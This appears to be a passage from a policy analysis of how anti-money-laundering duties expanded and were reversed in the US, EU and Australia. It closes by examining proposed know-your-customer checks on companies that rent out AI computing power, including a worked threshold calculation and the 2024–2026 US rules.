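As banks watched transactions more closely, launderers had more reason to use other businesses. Congress responded in 1994 by requiring money transmitters to register. This sequence is close to the pattern in the table above. Both the 1994 law and the ban on splitting transactions addressed weaknesses that are easy to understand. The ban also affected honest customers very little, because few of them had any reason to split transactions.

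The 1994 Act also told the Treasury to exempt more bank customers from cash reporting, with the aim of cutting banks' reports by at least 30 percent. This is the only numerical goal among the four cases, and it concerns the number of reports, not the amount of crime. The exemptions had little lasting effect, since banks told GAO decades later that they seldom used them. Congress also did not ensure that the transmitters were properly supervised, a job the IRS was still doing poorly in 2018.

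### Company ownership after the Panama Papers

The Panama Papers, the 2016 leak of a law firm's files on shell companies, led to investigations in more than 80 jurisdictions. The same year, FATF's evaluation of the United States identified the lack of timely, accurate information on who owns companies as a major gap.

The American reforms began before the leak. FinCEN had proposed in 2014 that banks should identify the owners of their corporate customers, and it finished the rule a few weeks after the leak. FATF had criticised the same gap in 2006, but its poor rating had not been enough to make Congress act. Judge and Kashyap say the leak affirmed and helped to shape the reforms. That seems about right, since it gave supporters of an existing proposal a vivid example.

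Congress went further in January 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required many companies to report their owners to FinCEN. One of its stated purposes was to bring the United States into line with international AML standards. That goal is measurable in a sense, but a country can meet it by passing a law, whether or not the law catches anyone.

In other respects this was the best prepared of the four extensions. FinCEN estimated that companies would spend about $22.7 billion on reporting in the first year and $5.6 billion in each later year. Congress ordered GAO to study how well the law worked two years after reporting began. Congress also told the Treasury to remove checks by banks that the new reports made unnecessary, although FinCEN was still only proposing changes to those checks in 2026. But the study could test the idea properly only if companies kept reporting, and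 FinCEN dropped the duty for American companies in 2025.

### The European Union after Danske Bank

In 2018 Denmark's largest bank, Danske Bank, reported that it had probably laundered tens of billions of euros through its small branch in Estonia. One of its managers had told the board about the problem years earlier. The chief executive had to resign under heavy media pressure.

In 2024, the EU adopted reforms that the European Commission had proposed in 2021. They created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) and a common rulebook that applies directly in every member state. According to IBTimes UK's *The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Drive*, AMLA should be fully operational in 2028. The article argues that the EU had tightened its rules repeatedly since 2005 without preventing scandals at Deutsche Bank, BNP Paribas and others, and it attributes this to dependence on national watchdogs,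 fragmented reporting and low fines. The article isn't a neutral account, since much of it concerns a billionaire's complaint about UBS, but the Commission reached a similar conclusion about national supervision.

A European supervisor, AMLA, is a reasonable response to the Danske case, because the branch and the head office were in different countries and supervisors in each could expect those in the other to deal with the problem. But the authorities may not have lacked information. The bank's board received a warning and the money kept flowing, so AMLA will help only if it acts on warnings that others ignore.

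Other parts of the package have no connection with Danske. For example, the rulebook will make professional football clubs obliged entities from 2029. Clubs may well be a channel for criminal money, but the failures at Danske's Estonian branch are not evidence of that. In large reforms, officials often use the political opportunity created by a scandal to pass proposals they already had.

The package also contains the clearest case of a bad result leading to the removal of a duty. Earlier EU rules required traders such as car dealers to carry out AML checks if they accepted €10,000 or more in cash. Legislators concluded that this hadn't worked, because traders understood their duties poorly, few authorities supervised them and few reports came in. The new rulebook releases most of these traders, thousands in all, from the duties, but it also restricts their customers by banning cash payments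 above €10,000 to businesses.

### Australia's accountants and lawyers

Australia extended its rules to accountants, lawyers, estate agents and some other businesses from 1 July 2026, to meet FATF's standards, which had covered these professions since 2003. Public Accountant quotes the head of AUSTRAC, Australia's AML regulator, as saying its job is to "harden the financial system against criminals seeking to profit from their crimes". He conceded that the extension would not eliminate laundering but said it would make it much harder.

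He also cited the more than A$1.2 billion in criminal assets that police had frozen since 2020 as a sign of how much the authorities were achieving. Police froze those assets before the extension, so the figure is at least as good an argument that the existing rules were working. FATF had cited low recoveries as a reason to strengthen its rules, while here a regulator cited the large sum frozen in support of an extension. If both kinds of result can be used to argue for expanding the rules, it is hard to imagine a result that would count against expansion.

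The Attorney-General's Department was more candid when it assessed the likely effect on crime in August 2024, saying that a lack of evidence limited its conclusions. Some evidence was available from Britain, where accountants have had AML duties for many years. The director of professional standards at a British accountants' institute told Public Accountant that the problems with the system's effectiveness were much the same as in 2007. More than 70 percent of his institute's members work alone, yet they have the same duties as firms like KPMG. His members bear the cost, so he has reason to complain, but his account should have prompted Australia to run a trial before extending the duties to nearly every accounting firm in the country.

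### How the four cases compare

"None known" in the table means that no such step has come to light, which is weaker than proof that lawmakers took none.

| Case | Measurable goal | Cost estimate | Review date | Older duty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: split transactions and money transmitters, 1986–1994 | 30% fewer cash reports from banks; none known for crime | None known | None known | Partly: more exemptions from cash reports, which banks seldom use |
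| US: company ownership, 2016–2021 | Meeting international standards; none known for crime | $22.7 billion in the first year, then $5.6 billion a year | GAO study two years after reporting began | Ordered: duplicate checks by banks, with changes still only proposed in 2026 |
| EU: new authority and rulebook, 2021–2024 | None known for crime | For the new authority; none known for all businesses together | Commission reviews from about 2030 | Yes: AML checks by most ordinary traders, with a cash limit in their place |
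| Australia: accountants and other professions, 2026 | Meeting FATF's standards; none known for crime | In a 2024 impact analysis | None known in the law; FATF's next evaluation is due in 2026–27 | Yes: a 1988 reporting law that newer rules had mostly replaced |

In all of these cases, lawmakers removed or eased some rules, or at least ordered that this be done, so the expansion wasn't a strict ratchet. Lawmakers also seem to have become more careful about estimating costs and scheduling reviews. But the relief was small compared with what they added. Australia repealed a largely obsolete law while extending its anti-money-laundering rules to whole professions, and American banks were still waiting in 2026 for relief that Congress had ordered five years earlier.

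No known goal in any of the four cases concerned crime, convictions or launderers' fees. Reviewers will therefore be able to check whether companies filed their reports and AMLA inspected enough banks, but they will have no agreed standard for deciding when a duty has failed. The EU's decision about traders is the best evidence of learning, because legislators looked at what a duty had produced and dropped it. The American ban on split transactions also looks like learning, because people were visibly getting around the old rule.

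The case for a company ownership register is harder to judge. The leak was strong evidence that criminals and tax evaders used shell companies, but not that a register would stop them. Australia has the weakest case, because it justified its rules mainly as compliance with a standard, and its own officials said they lacked evidence of the effect on crime. If lawyers and accountants really were the weakest channel, Australian launderers should soon be paying more or trying other routes. The government could still test this by having police look for both changes in the cases they investigate over the next few years.

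## When expansion has stopped or reversed

The United States has stopped or reversed the expansion of AML rules twice. In 1999, regulators dropped a plan for customer checks after a public protest. Since 2025, the Treasury has ended one large reporting duty, postponed another and withdrawn several proposals. These cases show that AML rules are not fully self-reinforcing, as they would be if every failure produced new duties and every duty created people who defend it.

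### The "Know Your Customer" proposal of 1998

In December 1998, four American banking regulators published nearly identical proposals called "Know Your Customer". Banks would have had to identify their customers, find out where their money came from, determine which transactions were normal for each customer, monitor accounts for unusual activity, and report what looked suspicious.

The FDIC received 254,394 comments on the proposal, and only 105 supported it, according to its notice of withdrawal, *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999). Most of the comments came from private citizens who saw the proposal as an invasion of privacy. Some also argued that it wouldn't prevent laundering and that banks would pass the cost on to customers.

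The number of comments partly reflects how well the opponents organised. The Libertarian Party, a small party that favours minimal government, set up a website that sent comments to the FDIC. In American Banker's *Privacy Advocates Make Hay From Failed Laundering Rule*, a party spokesman claimed the site had produced 71 percent of the letters, or about 180,000. He had a motive to exaggerate, since the party hoped to recruit the people who had signed.

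But another regulator's comment count supports him. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed much the same rule and received just over 16,000 comments, according to its *"Know Your Customer" Requirements* (1999). A spontaneous protest would probably have split more evenly between the two agencies. Even without the Libertarian letters, though, the FDIC would have received about 74,000 comments. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also campaigned, as part of what it called a "left-right-center alliance".

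The American Bankers Association turned against the proposal only when the plan was already in trouble, according to American Banker's *Banks Join Opposition As Tide Turns*, arguing that it went far beyond what regulators had promised. Banks complained about the cost, about competitors without the same duties, and about losing staff time they needed to prepare their computers for the year 2000. In March 1999 the Senate voted 88 to 0 to tell the regulators to drop the plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Won’t Require Banks to Monitor Customers*, and all four regulators dropped it.

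The protest stopped a new duty but did not remove existing ones. *Lawmaker Wants Financial Privacy*, a news report reposted by the Media Awareness Project, says that Republican congressman Ron Paul's bill against the proposal attracted co-sponsors, while his bill to repeal the Bank Secrecy Act had none. Much of the monitoring continued without the rule. The OCC said most national banks already had such policies, and in April the ACLU (1999) complained that banks were still spying on their customers.

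### What came back after 2001

Congress enacted part of the defeated plan less than three years later. The USA PATRIOT Act made banks verify their customers' identities. It also made AML programmes mandatory for financial institutions, according to FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). FinCEN's 2016 rule on customer due diligence later added formal risk profiles and ongoing monitoring.

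Banks already had to report suspicious transactions in 1998, so the main part of the plan that never returned as a general rule is the duty to find out where every customer's money comes from. In practice, banks often ask risky customers anyway. The protest delayed mandatory identity checks by a few years and formal risk profiles by nearly two decades, which benefited people who valued their privacy.

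### Ownership reporting by American companies

The end of ownership reporting was a larger reversal, because companies had already started to comply. The Corporate Transparency Act required existing companies to tell FinCEN who owned them by 1 January 2025. Land Line's *BOI reporting*, an article for truck drivers who own small businesses, describes how a federal court blocked the law on 3 December 2024, an appeals court revived it on 23 December, and a different panel of the same court suspended it again on 26 December. Another ruling restored the reporting requirement in February 2025.

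In March 2025 the Treasury said it would not penalise American companies for failing to report. It then exempted them altogether through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The states challenging it say the number of companies that must report has fallen from more than 32 million to fewer than 30,000, all of them foreign.

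Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the change as cutting red tape for law-abiding owners "without compromising our national security", in the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). FinCEN originally estimated the burden at $22.7 billion for the first year, which comes to about $700 per company. The interim rule had already removed nearly all of it, so the final rule saved only about $233,000 more in the first year, according to GAO.

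Supporters of the rule included the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government (*Advocacy Commends FinCEN Interim Final Rule on Beneficial Ownership*, 2025). In *Treasury publishes final rule removing BOI reporting requirements for U.S. companies* (2025), the community banks' trade association, ICBA, repeated its request that FinCEN also stop requiring banks to collect ownership information. FinCEN kept that duty, so banks that had hoped a government register would save them work still had to collect the information themselves, with almost no register to draw on.

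The anti-corruption group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington objected that the interim rule weakened law enforcement (*Comment of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington*, 2025). Police organisations and members of Congress from both parties had similar concerns, according to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026). None of these opponents sells compliance software or certifies compliance staff, which counts slightly against the theory that suppliers keep the rules in place. However, vendors never stood to earn much from a short form that companies fill in themselves.

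FinCEN received 137 comments on the interim rule, according to a copy of the official page on regalert.today. The contrast with 1999 doesn't show that the public approved. Business owners had little reason to write once the rule had freed them from a duty, and people whom a register might one day protect from fraud don't know that they would benefit.

In October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to challenge FinCEN's exemption. They argue that Congress never authorised FinCEN to exempt more than 99.9 percent of the companies the Act covers, as the National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* explains. They also point out that a foreign company can avoid reporting by setting up an American subsidiary. The exemption stays in force while the case continues, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial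 Ownership Reporting Rule*.

The Act is still law, and on 5 October the Supreme Court declined to review a decision upholding it. A court or a later administration could therefore bring reporting back without a vote in Congress. By February 2027, FinCEN plans to delete the information it has already collected. If it does, reporting would be harder to restore because millions of companies would have to file again.

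### Postponed duties and lighter enforcement

Investment advisers were due to start running AML programmes and filing SARs in January 2026, but FinCEN has postponed the date to January 2028. It wanted to review whether the rule suits different kinds of firms and to give them more time to prepare, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Issues Final Rule to Postpone Effective Date of Investment Adviser Rule*. The advisers benefit most directly from the delay, and their duties may also become lighter. American Banker's *Fincen to punt advisor rule, seeks stablecoin feedback* reports that FinCEN plans to make the rule less burdensome. FinCEN has not repealed the rule, so the duties will begin in 2028 unless it acts again.

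FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would change how strictly supervisors enforce existing duties. They would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and less on isolated or technical ones. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Bank supervisors would also have to consult FinCEN before taking major AML action, and examiners could not replace a bank's reasonable judgement about risk with their own, according to FinCEN. This addresses the large banks' complaint that examiners make them spend time on irrelevant details.

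Bessent's stated aim is to let banks "de-prioritize lower risks", but Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* notes that the proposal leaves the rules on SARs and cash reports unchanged. Banks would still need the same basic AML programme. FinCEN has not yet finalised the proposal, which would take effect a year after it does so.

It is too early to say that FinCEN has become lenient with serious offenders. In August 2026, it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer and its second against that firm. State regulators can also act on their own. In July, Swedbank agreed to a $50 million settlement with New York's financial regulator for withholding information.

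### Withdrawn cryptocurrency proposals

The Treasury also dropped three proposals that had never taken effect. One, from 2020, would have required banks and money transmitters to record and verify details of many transfers involving self-hosted wallets, which people use to hold cryptocurrency without a company in between. Another, from 2023, covered "mixers", services that pool users' payments to make them harder to trace.

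FinCEN withdrew both in October 2026. It still believed that criminals use mixers but accepted that its broad definition could discourage lawful activity and create a large reporting burden, according to The Block's *Treasury withdraws crypto mixing rule* (2026). Coinbase, a crypto exchange, had objected that without a minimum amount, institutions would have to report masses of transactions that nobody found suspicious.

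In November, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew the third proposal, also from 2020. It would have lowered the threshold for cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250. Financial institutions must keep records of transfers at or above the threshold and pass some of the information on to the next institution. The agencies said that more than five years had passed, the cryptocurrency industry had changed, and they wanted more public input, according to The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026). Two cryptocurrency lobby groups, Coin Center and the Crypto Council for Innovation, welcomed the decision. FinCEN had originally argued that criminals were moving money in smaller amounts, and it did not say this had changed.

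### How much the core duties changed

| Subject | Effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership reports by American companies | Duty removed | Final rule in force; states suing to overturn it |
| AML duties for investment advisers | Duty postponed | Start date moved to January 2028 |
| Supervision of AML programmes | Lighter enforcement of existing duties | Proposed in April |
| Self-hosted wallets and mixers | Planned duties abandoned | Withdrawn in October |
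| Records of cross-border transfers from $250 | Planned extension abandoned | Withdrawn in November; $3,000 threshold unchanged |
| Repeated ownership checks by banks | Duty reduced | Relief in force since February; proposal to make it permanent |

Only the changes to ownership information removed work that the law already required. Banks must still identify their customers, monitor accounts, file SARs and report cash transactions above $10,000. These duties account for most compliance spending, so the retreat has probably saved banks little so far.

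Reversals show that AML rules can shrink. Duties may still become hard to remove once banks have built departments around them. The Treasury exempted companies from filing ownership reports little more than a year after filing began, whereas banks have filed cash reports for over fifty years.

### What Executive Order 14406 asks of banks

The administration found a new use for some duties while it was cutting others. In May 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14406, *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (White House, 2026), which gives two main reasons for closer checks on customers. One is crime, including terrorism, drug trafficking and tax evasion. The other is credit risk, because borrowers without legal status might lose their wages if the government deports them.

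The order told the Treasury to warn banks about signs that employers were paying unauthorised workers off the books. One sign is repeated small cash withdrawals that coincide with paydays. Another is a customer without verified legal status who opens an account with an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN), which the tax authority gives to people who can't get a Social Security number. The order says banks may need to check such customers more closely.

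It also told the Treasury to propose, within 90 days, stronger due diligence rules that would let banks ask about immigration status and permission to work where relevant to fraud, sanctions evasion or other illicit finance. Regulators had to consider the risks of identity cards that foreign consulates issue to their citizens. The policy had begun by November 2025, when FinCEN issued an alert about cross-border transfers involving "illegal aliens", according to NASCUS's *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) Updates*.

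The order's evidence supports the crime argument only loosely. The order cites an analysis of Chinese laundering networks in which foreign passport holders used American accounts to help launder more than $312 billion. But foreign passport holders include students, tourists and legal residents, so the figure does not show how much laundering involves people without legal status. The credit argument also has little to do with money laundering, since a borrower can lose his job without committing any financial crime.

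The order is also somewhat inconsistent with the rest of the Treasury's programme. It calls on banks to identify the real owners of accounts, but three months later FinCEN announced that it would delete its own records of American owners. FinCEN also dropped the plan to keep records of more small cross-border transfers six months after the order, even though the order warns that criminals and terrorists use them.

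### The November 2026 due diligence proposal

FinCEN carried out part of the order on 17 November 2026 with a proposal that combines relief with new checks. Under a permanent change, banks would have to identify a company's owners only when the company opens its first account, when they have reason to doubt the earlier information, or when their own risk procedures call for it. They could get the information from a third party if the customer certified it. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) supports the relief from repeated checks because collecting the same details again has little value and annoys customers.

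The proposal would also bar banks from accepting an ITIN as the identifying number of a company's owner. A restaurant owner with an ITIN but no Social Security number could still give a passport number, so he would not necessarily lose his account because of this change alone. The change would not apply to the separate rules on identifying individual customers, according to the National Law Review.

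Questions about immigration status could matter more to him. The proposal says banks may ask these questions when "risk indicators or supervisory concerns" justify it, but it defines neither term, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026). Holland & Knight stress that banks would have no general duty to ask. Even so, a bank that knows its examiners care about the subject may treat the permission as an instruction, much as banks file SARs to be safe.

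A bank rarely gets into trouble for filing a needless SAR, but a customer could sue it for discrimination over a needless question about immigration. WilmerHale also warns that Congress, the states or a later administration may investigate why banks asked and whether they passed the answers to immigration authorities. Banks would therefore face risks whether or not they asked, and some might turn away customers they would otherwise have to question.

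The proposal would narrow the checks on companies that open several accounts, but for immigrant business owners it would redirect the same checks toward immigration enforcement. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. Until FinCEN issues a final rule, the 2016 rule and the February 2026 relief still apply.

### New duties during the retreat

The United States was adding duties in the same period. In 2025, Congress decided to treat issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a fixed value, as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a joint proposal with the banking regulators, would require issuers to identify their customers. The issuers' wider AML and sanctions duties are due to take effect by 18 January 2027, according to BDO.

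In September 2026, FinCEN renewed an unusually strict reporting order but narrowed the area it covers. The order requires money transmitters and similar businesses along parts of the border with Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000, a tenth of the usual threshold. The renewal, which runs until March 2027, dropped California and Arizona and limited the order to certain postcodes in Texas and New Mexico.

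Other countries did not follow the American retreat. Australia extended its rules to lawyers and accountants in July 2026, and the EU is still preparing its new rulebook. The EU and Switzerland have kept rules on self-hosted wallets, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *FinCEN abandons its planned crypto travel rule*.

### What makes a reversal likely

Four conditions seem to help stop or reverse expansion: people can see what a duty costs them, those who pay are organised, the duty affects a broad public directly, and political leaders are willing to act.

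Ownership reporting met all four conditions. Millions of small-business owners had to fill in a government form by a deadline. A small-business association took its case against the law as far as the Supreme Court, and the new administration had promised deregulation. In 1999 nobody had yet paid anything, but almost everyone had a bank account and could understand the threat to their privacy. The Libertarian Party's spokesman said the issue's appeal was that it was "very simple".

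The Treasury has never raised the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions, even though banks are well organised and have long complained about it. Their customers seldom see the reports, so there has been little public pressure to change it. If Bessent does relax the reporting requirements, it would show that banks can succeed without a public protest when the Treasury's leadership is on their side.

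A new duty can be stopped without broad public opposition. Cryptocurrency companies filed thousands of comments against the 2020 wallet proposal, according to CoinDesk's *R.I.P. Unhosted Wallet Rule* (2024). They also won a 15-day extension of the comment period, which pushed the decision past the change of president in January 2021. The proposal then stalled. CoinDesk reported its official withdrawal in August 2024, but FinCEN published a formal notice only in October 2026, under an administration friendlier to the industry. Investment advisers also won a delay without mass protest.

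Political leadership looks like the most important condition, because it was present in every completed reversal and its absence helps explain why the rules expanded in 2001. Banks and privacy groups had the same interests after the September 11 attacks, but politicians who had voted unanimously against customer checks now wanted them. Protest can also create this leadership, as it did in the Senate in 1999. But we can't tell how much each condition matters from a few American cases, most of them under one administration. A better test would also include the many duties that governments adopted despite organised opposition.

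Evidence about crime played little part in any of these decisions. The FDIC cited public opposition, the Treasury cited red tape, and FinCEN cited the burden of reporting and the effect on lawful users. None of them claimed to have measured a requirement's effect on crime and found it too small. The Treasury exempted American companies from ownership reporting less than 15 months after the first reports came in, too early for anyone to have learned whether the reports helped catch criminals.

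## What customer checks on computing power would require

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for computing power would give companies that rent out AI chips some of the duties banks have toward their account holders. Researchers have designed such a scheme in detail, and the US Commerce Department proposed one in 2024. As of December 2026, the only US version in force is a narrower export rule aimed at Chinese and other restricted customers of data centres abroad.

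### Why governments look at compute

Developers train a leading AI model by running thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reported that the computing power used in training had grown 55 million-fold since 2010, and that hardware prices had not fallen nearly as fast. Most developers can't afford data centres on that scale, so they rent chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

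A government that wants to know who is training large AI models could ask a handful of sellers. The sellers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they charge by the hour. An order for 10,000 chips is hard to miss, so sellers would have an easier job than banks, which have to spot launderers' payments that can look like anyone else's.

Customer checks work less well when a developer isn't an ordinary cloud customer. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud* that some leading AI firms run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with cloud companies. They would count internal use too, so that a firm couldn't avoid the rules by supplying itself. Compute is also a poor measure of how dangerous small models are. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some of these models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons, and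 they leave that problem to other safeguards.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim started from a gap in American export controls, which let Chinese companies rent the best chips even though they couldn't legally buy them. They opposed a complete ban on these rentals, partly because a provider can switch off a rented chip at any time but can't recall an exported one. They wanted the government to first find out who was renting, then restrict the customers that worried it.

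The scheme would cover providers with enough chips to train a frontier model, meaning a highly capable model that could have dangerous abilities. Egan and Heim left open whether to include hardware sellers and technology companies that use their own chips.

Only customers using at least a set amount of computing power would face checks. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They did not specify a number of operations. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train and reasoned that customers of this size could afford the paperwork.

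They also wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. They expected training runs to double in size every 6 to 12 months, which would make the largest runs 8 to 64 times bigger in three years. If the threshold stayed the same, it would cover many more companies, much as inflation has widened the reach of the $10,000 cash rule. But developers are learning to get the same results from less compute, which could justify lowering the threshold.

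A customer approaching the threshold would go through these steps:

1. The provider collects the company's registration documents, address, tax number and list of directors. It also collects the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identification number of key staff and owners, and checks what it can against government registries.
2. The customer explains in general terms what it wants the compute for. If it plans to sublet the chips, the provider looks into who will use them.
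3. The provider watches for changes, such as an order that outgrows the stated project, or signs of training by a customer that said it would only run an existing model.
4. The provider keeps a record of the large orders it fills or refuses.
5. If the customer matches a "high-risk" profile set by the government, the provider reports it.
6. If the customer breaks the scheme's rules, the government can order the provider to pause or end its access.

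Some of the suggested risk factors, such as a name on a sanctions list, would be easy to apply, but others need judgement. A director with a post at a Chinese research institute may be a security risk or just an academic. Another warning sign is a request for far more compute than today's leading models use, but any company trying to build a better model might make such a request.

### What the scheme takes from banking

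Most of these steps come from AML law, including the rule that anyone who holds at least 25 percent of a company counts as an owner. Egan and Heim also borrowed the idea of an international standard-setter like FATF and suggested considering rewards for whistleblowers.

Regulators did little to enforce American cash-reporting rules until 1985, when they fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply, and customers tried harder to evade it. Egan and Heim also concluded from this that regulators should be willing to impose substantial penalties for deliberate violations. The episode is good evidence that fines make banks file reports, but not that the extra reports were useful.

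Banks have to identify every customer. The biggest change is that compute providers would only have to identify customers above a threshold, which would exclude nearly all of them. Providers would also know less about what their customers do than banks, which see the amount of each payment and who sent it. Egan and Heim wanted providers to rely on chip-hours and how the chips are connected, without looking at a customer's code or data. Some providers sell "confidential" computing that makes it technically impossible for them to see either. Providers would therefore find it hard to verify what customers say they are using the chips for.

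Egan and Heim counted partly on the American ownership register, which was about to open, to identify the owners of shell companies. The Treasury has since exempted American companies from the register, so a provider would have to rely mostly on what those customers chose to disclose.

### A customer crosses the threshold

Suppose the government sets the threshold at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what outside researchers estimate GPT-4's training took. A start-up rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that the start-up gets 40 percent of this. After 1,400 hours, or about 58 days, its total is

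10,000 chips × 1,400 hours × 3,600 seconds × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the bill comes to $42 million, which is close to the estimate for GPT-4.

If the start-up signs a three-month contract, the provider knows before the work starts that the order will cross the threshold, and can do the checks then. If the start-up pays month by month, the provider must keep a running total, which reaches about half the threshold after 30 days. Egan and Heim admit that spotting such customers in advance is difficult, though they think chip scarcity helps because large customers have to book ahead.

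The provider's meter shows 14 million chip-hours, but not how efficiently the start-up used them. Counting every chip as running at its maximum speed would put the start-up over the threshold after about 23 days instead of 58. Any workable rule would have to specify how to calculate computation from chip-hours.

Chip-hours also include work other than training. A company could pass 2 × 10²⁵ operations just by running a popular chatbot for long enough. Egan and Heim's scheme applies to training, so the provider would have to distinguish training from other work, for example by looking at how the customer wants its chips connected.

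The start-up could also split its computing among providers, much like structuring cash deposits. If it rented 2,500 chips from each of four providers, each would see only 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the threshold. This is less convenient than splitting deposits, because developers prefer one large cluster with fast connections, but a provider acting alone would miss it. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information. Because that might conflict with American competition law, they also ask for official guidance on what the law allows.

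### A wider role for providers

Heim and colleagues, including Egan, later proposed that providers protect models and data from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify what customers tell regulators, and enforce the rules by restricting access. For example, a provider might refuse to run a model whose developer lacked a required licence.

This goes well beyond a bank's identity check, which doesn't require the bank to certify what its customer sells. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably work out from information they already hold whether a customer is training a model and how much compute it has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, providers can't yet confirm what data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Confidential computing might eventually let customers prove such things without revealing the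 rest of their code and data, but this needs more research.

The parts of the plan closest to ordinary billing are the most feasible. If a law required more, regulators would have to inspect the developers directly or rely on what the developers tell them.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American controls on exports with military uses, published a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing resources on which customers run software they choose.

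The Commerce Department's proposed rule had its legal basis in two executive orders, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021 to make it harder for foreign hackers to use American servers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, added concerns about AI.

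Under the proposal, cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security could also have imposed "special measures" to restrict malicious users' access. The proposal included audits, government approval of each provider's identification programme, and civil and criminal penalties, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. It also defined cloud services broadly enough to include some that have little to do with training AI, such as the systems that translate web addresses.

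Providers would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign person that they knew "could result" in training a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. "Knowledge" included being aware of a high probability. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, BIS left the technical definition of such a model to the Secretary of Commerce. Biden's order had used a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the start-up in the example would need about 290 days to reach.

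Egan and Heim would check only the largest customers, whatever their nationality. Commerce would instead have checked foreign customers of any size, including someone renting a small server for a website, and no Americans. In practice, providers would probably have had to ask Americans for some information too, to tell who was foreign.

The proposal was apparently still pending in December 2026. Its comment period closed in April 2024, and no final rule or formal withdrawal is known to have followed. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not enacted. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks rest mainly on Trump's own 2021 order, so his administration could probably still finish that part.

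### Renters, chips and model users

People often discuss compute KYC together with chip tracking and with identity checks on people who use AI models. All three could help keep AI away from dangerous users, but they collect different information.

| Measure | Who does the checking | What they learn | American position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute KYC | Companies that rent out chips | Who is renting and how much | 2024 proposal pending; export rule in force for data centres abroad |
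| Chip tracking | Chipmakers and data centres | Where each chip is | Bill moving through Congress; Nvidia requires it of some customers |
| Checks on model users | AI companies | Who is using a finished model | No general legal duty known |

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A location tracker could reveal that a chip had been smuggled to China, but it would not detect a rental in which the chip stayed in Malaysia and a Chinese company used it over the internet.

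Identity checks on customers who rent computing power wouldn't reveal much about the users of finished models either. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack may use very little computing power and have no contact with the company that owns the chips. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, though they think the same tools could help if governments decided to regulate those services.

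### The export rule of November 2026

For years, BIS told companies that providing computing power was not an export, because no chip or software changed hands. In May 2025 it became stricter, warning that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS also stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to license chip exports worldwide.

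The Remote Access rule replaced that plan and took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). As an interim final rule, it is already binding, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or any of 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

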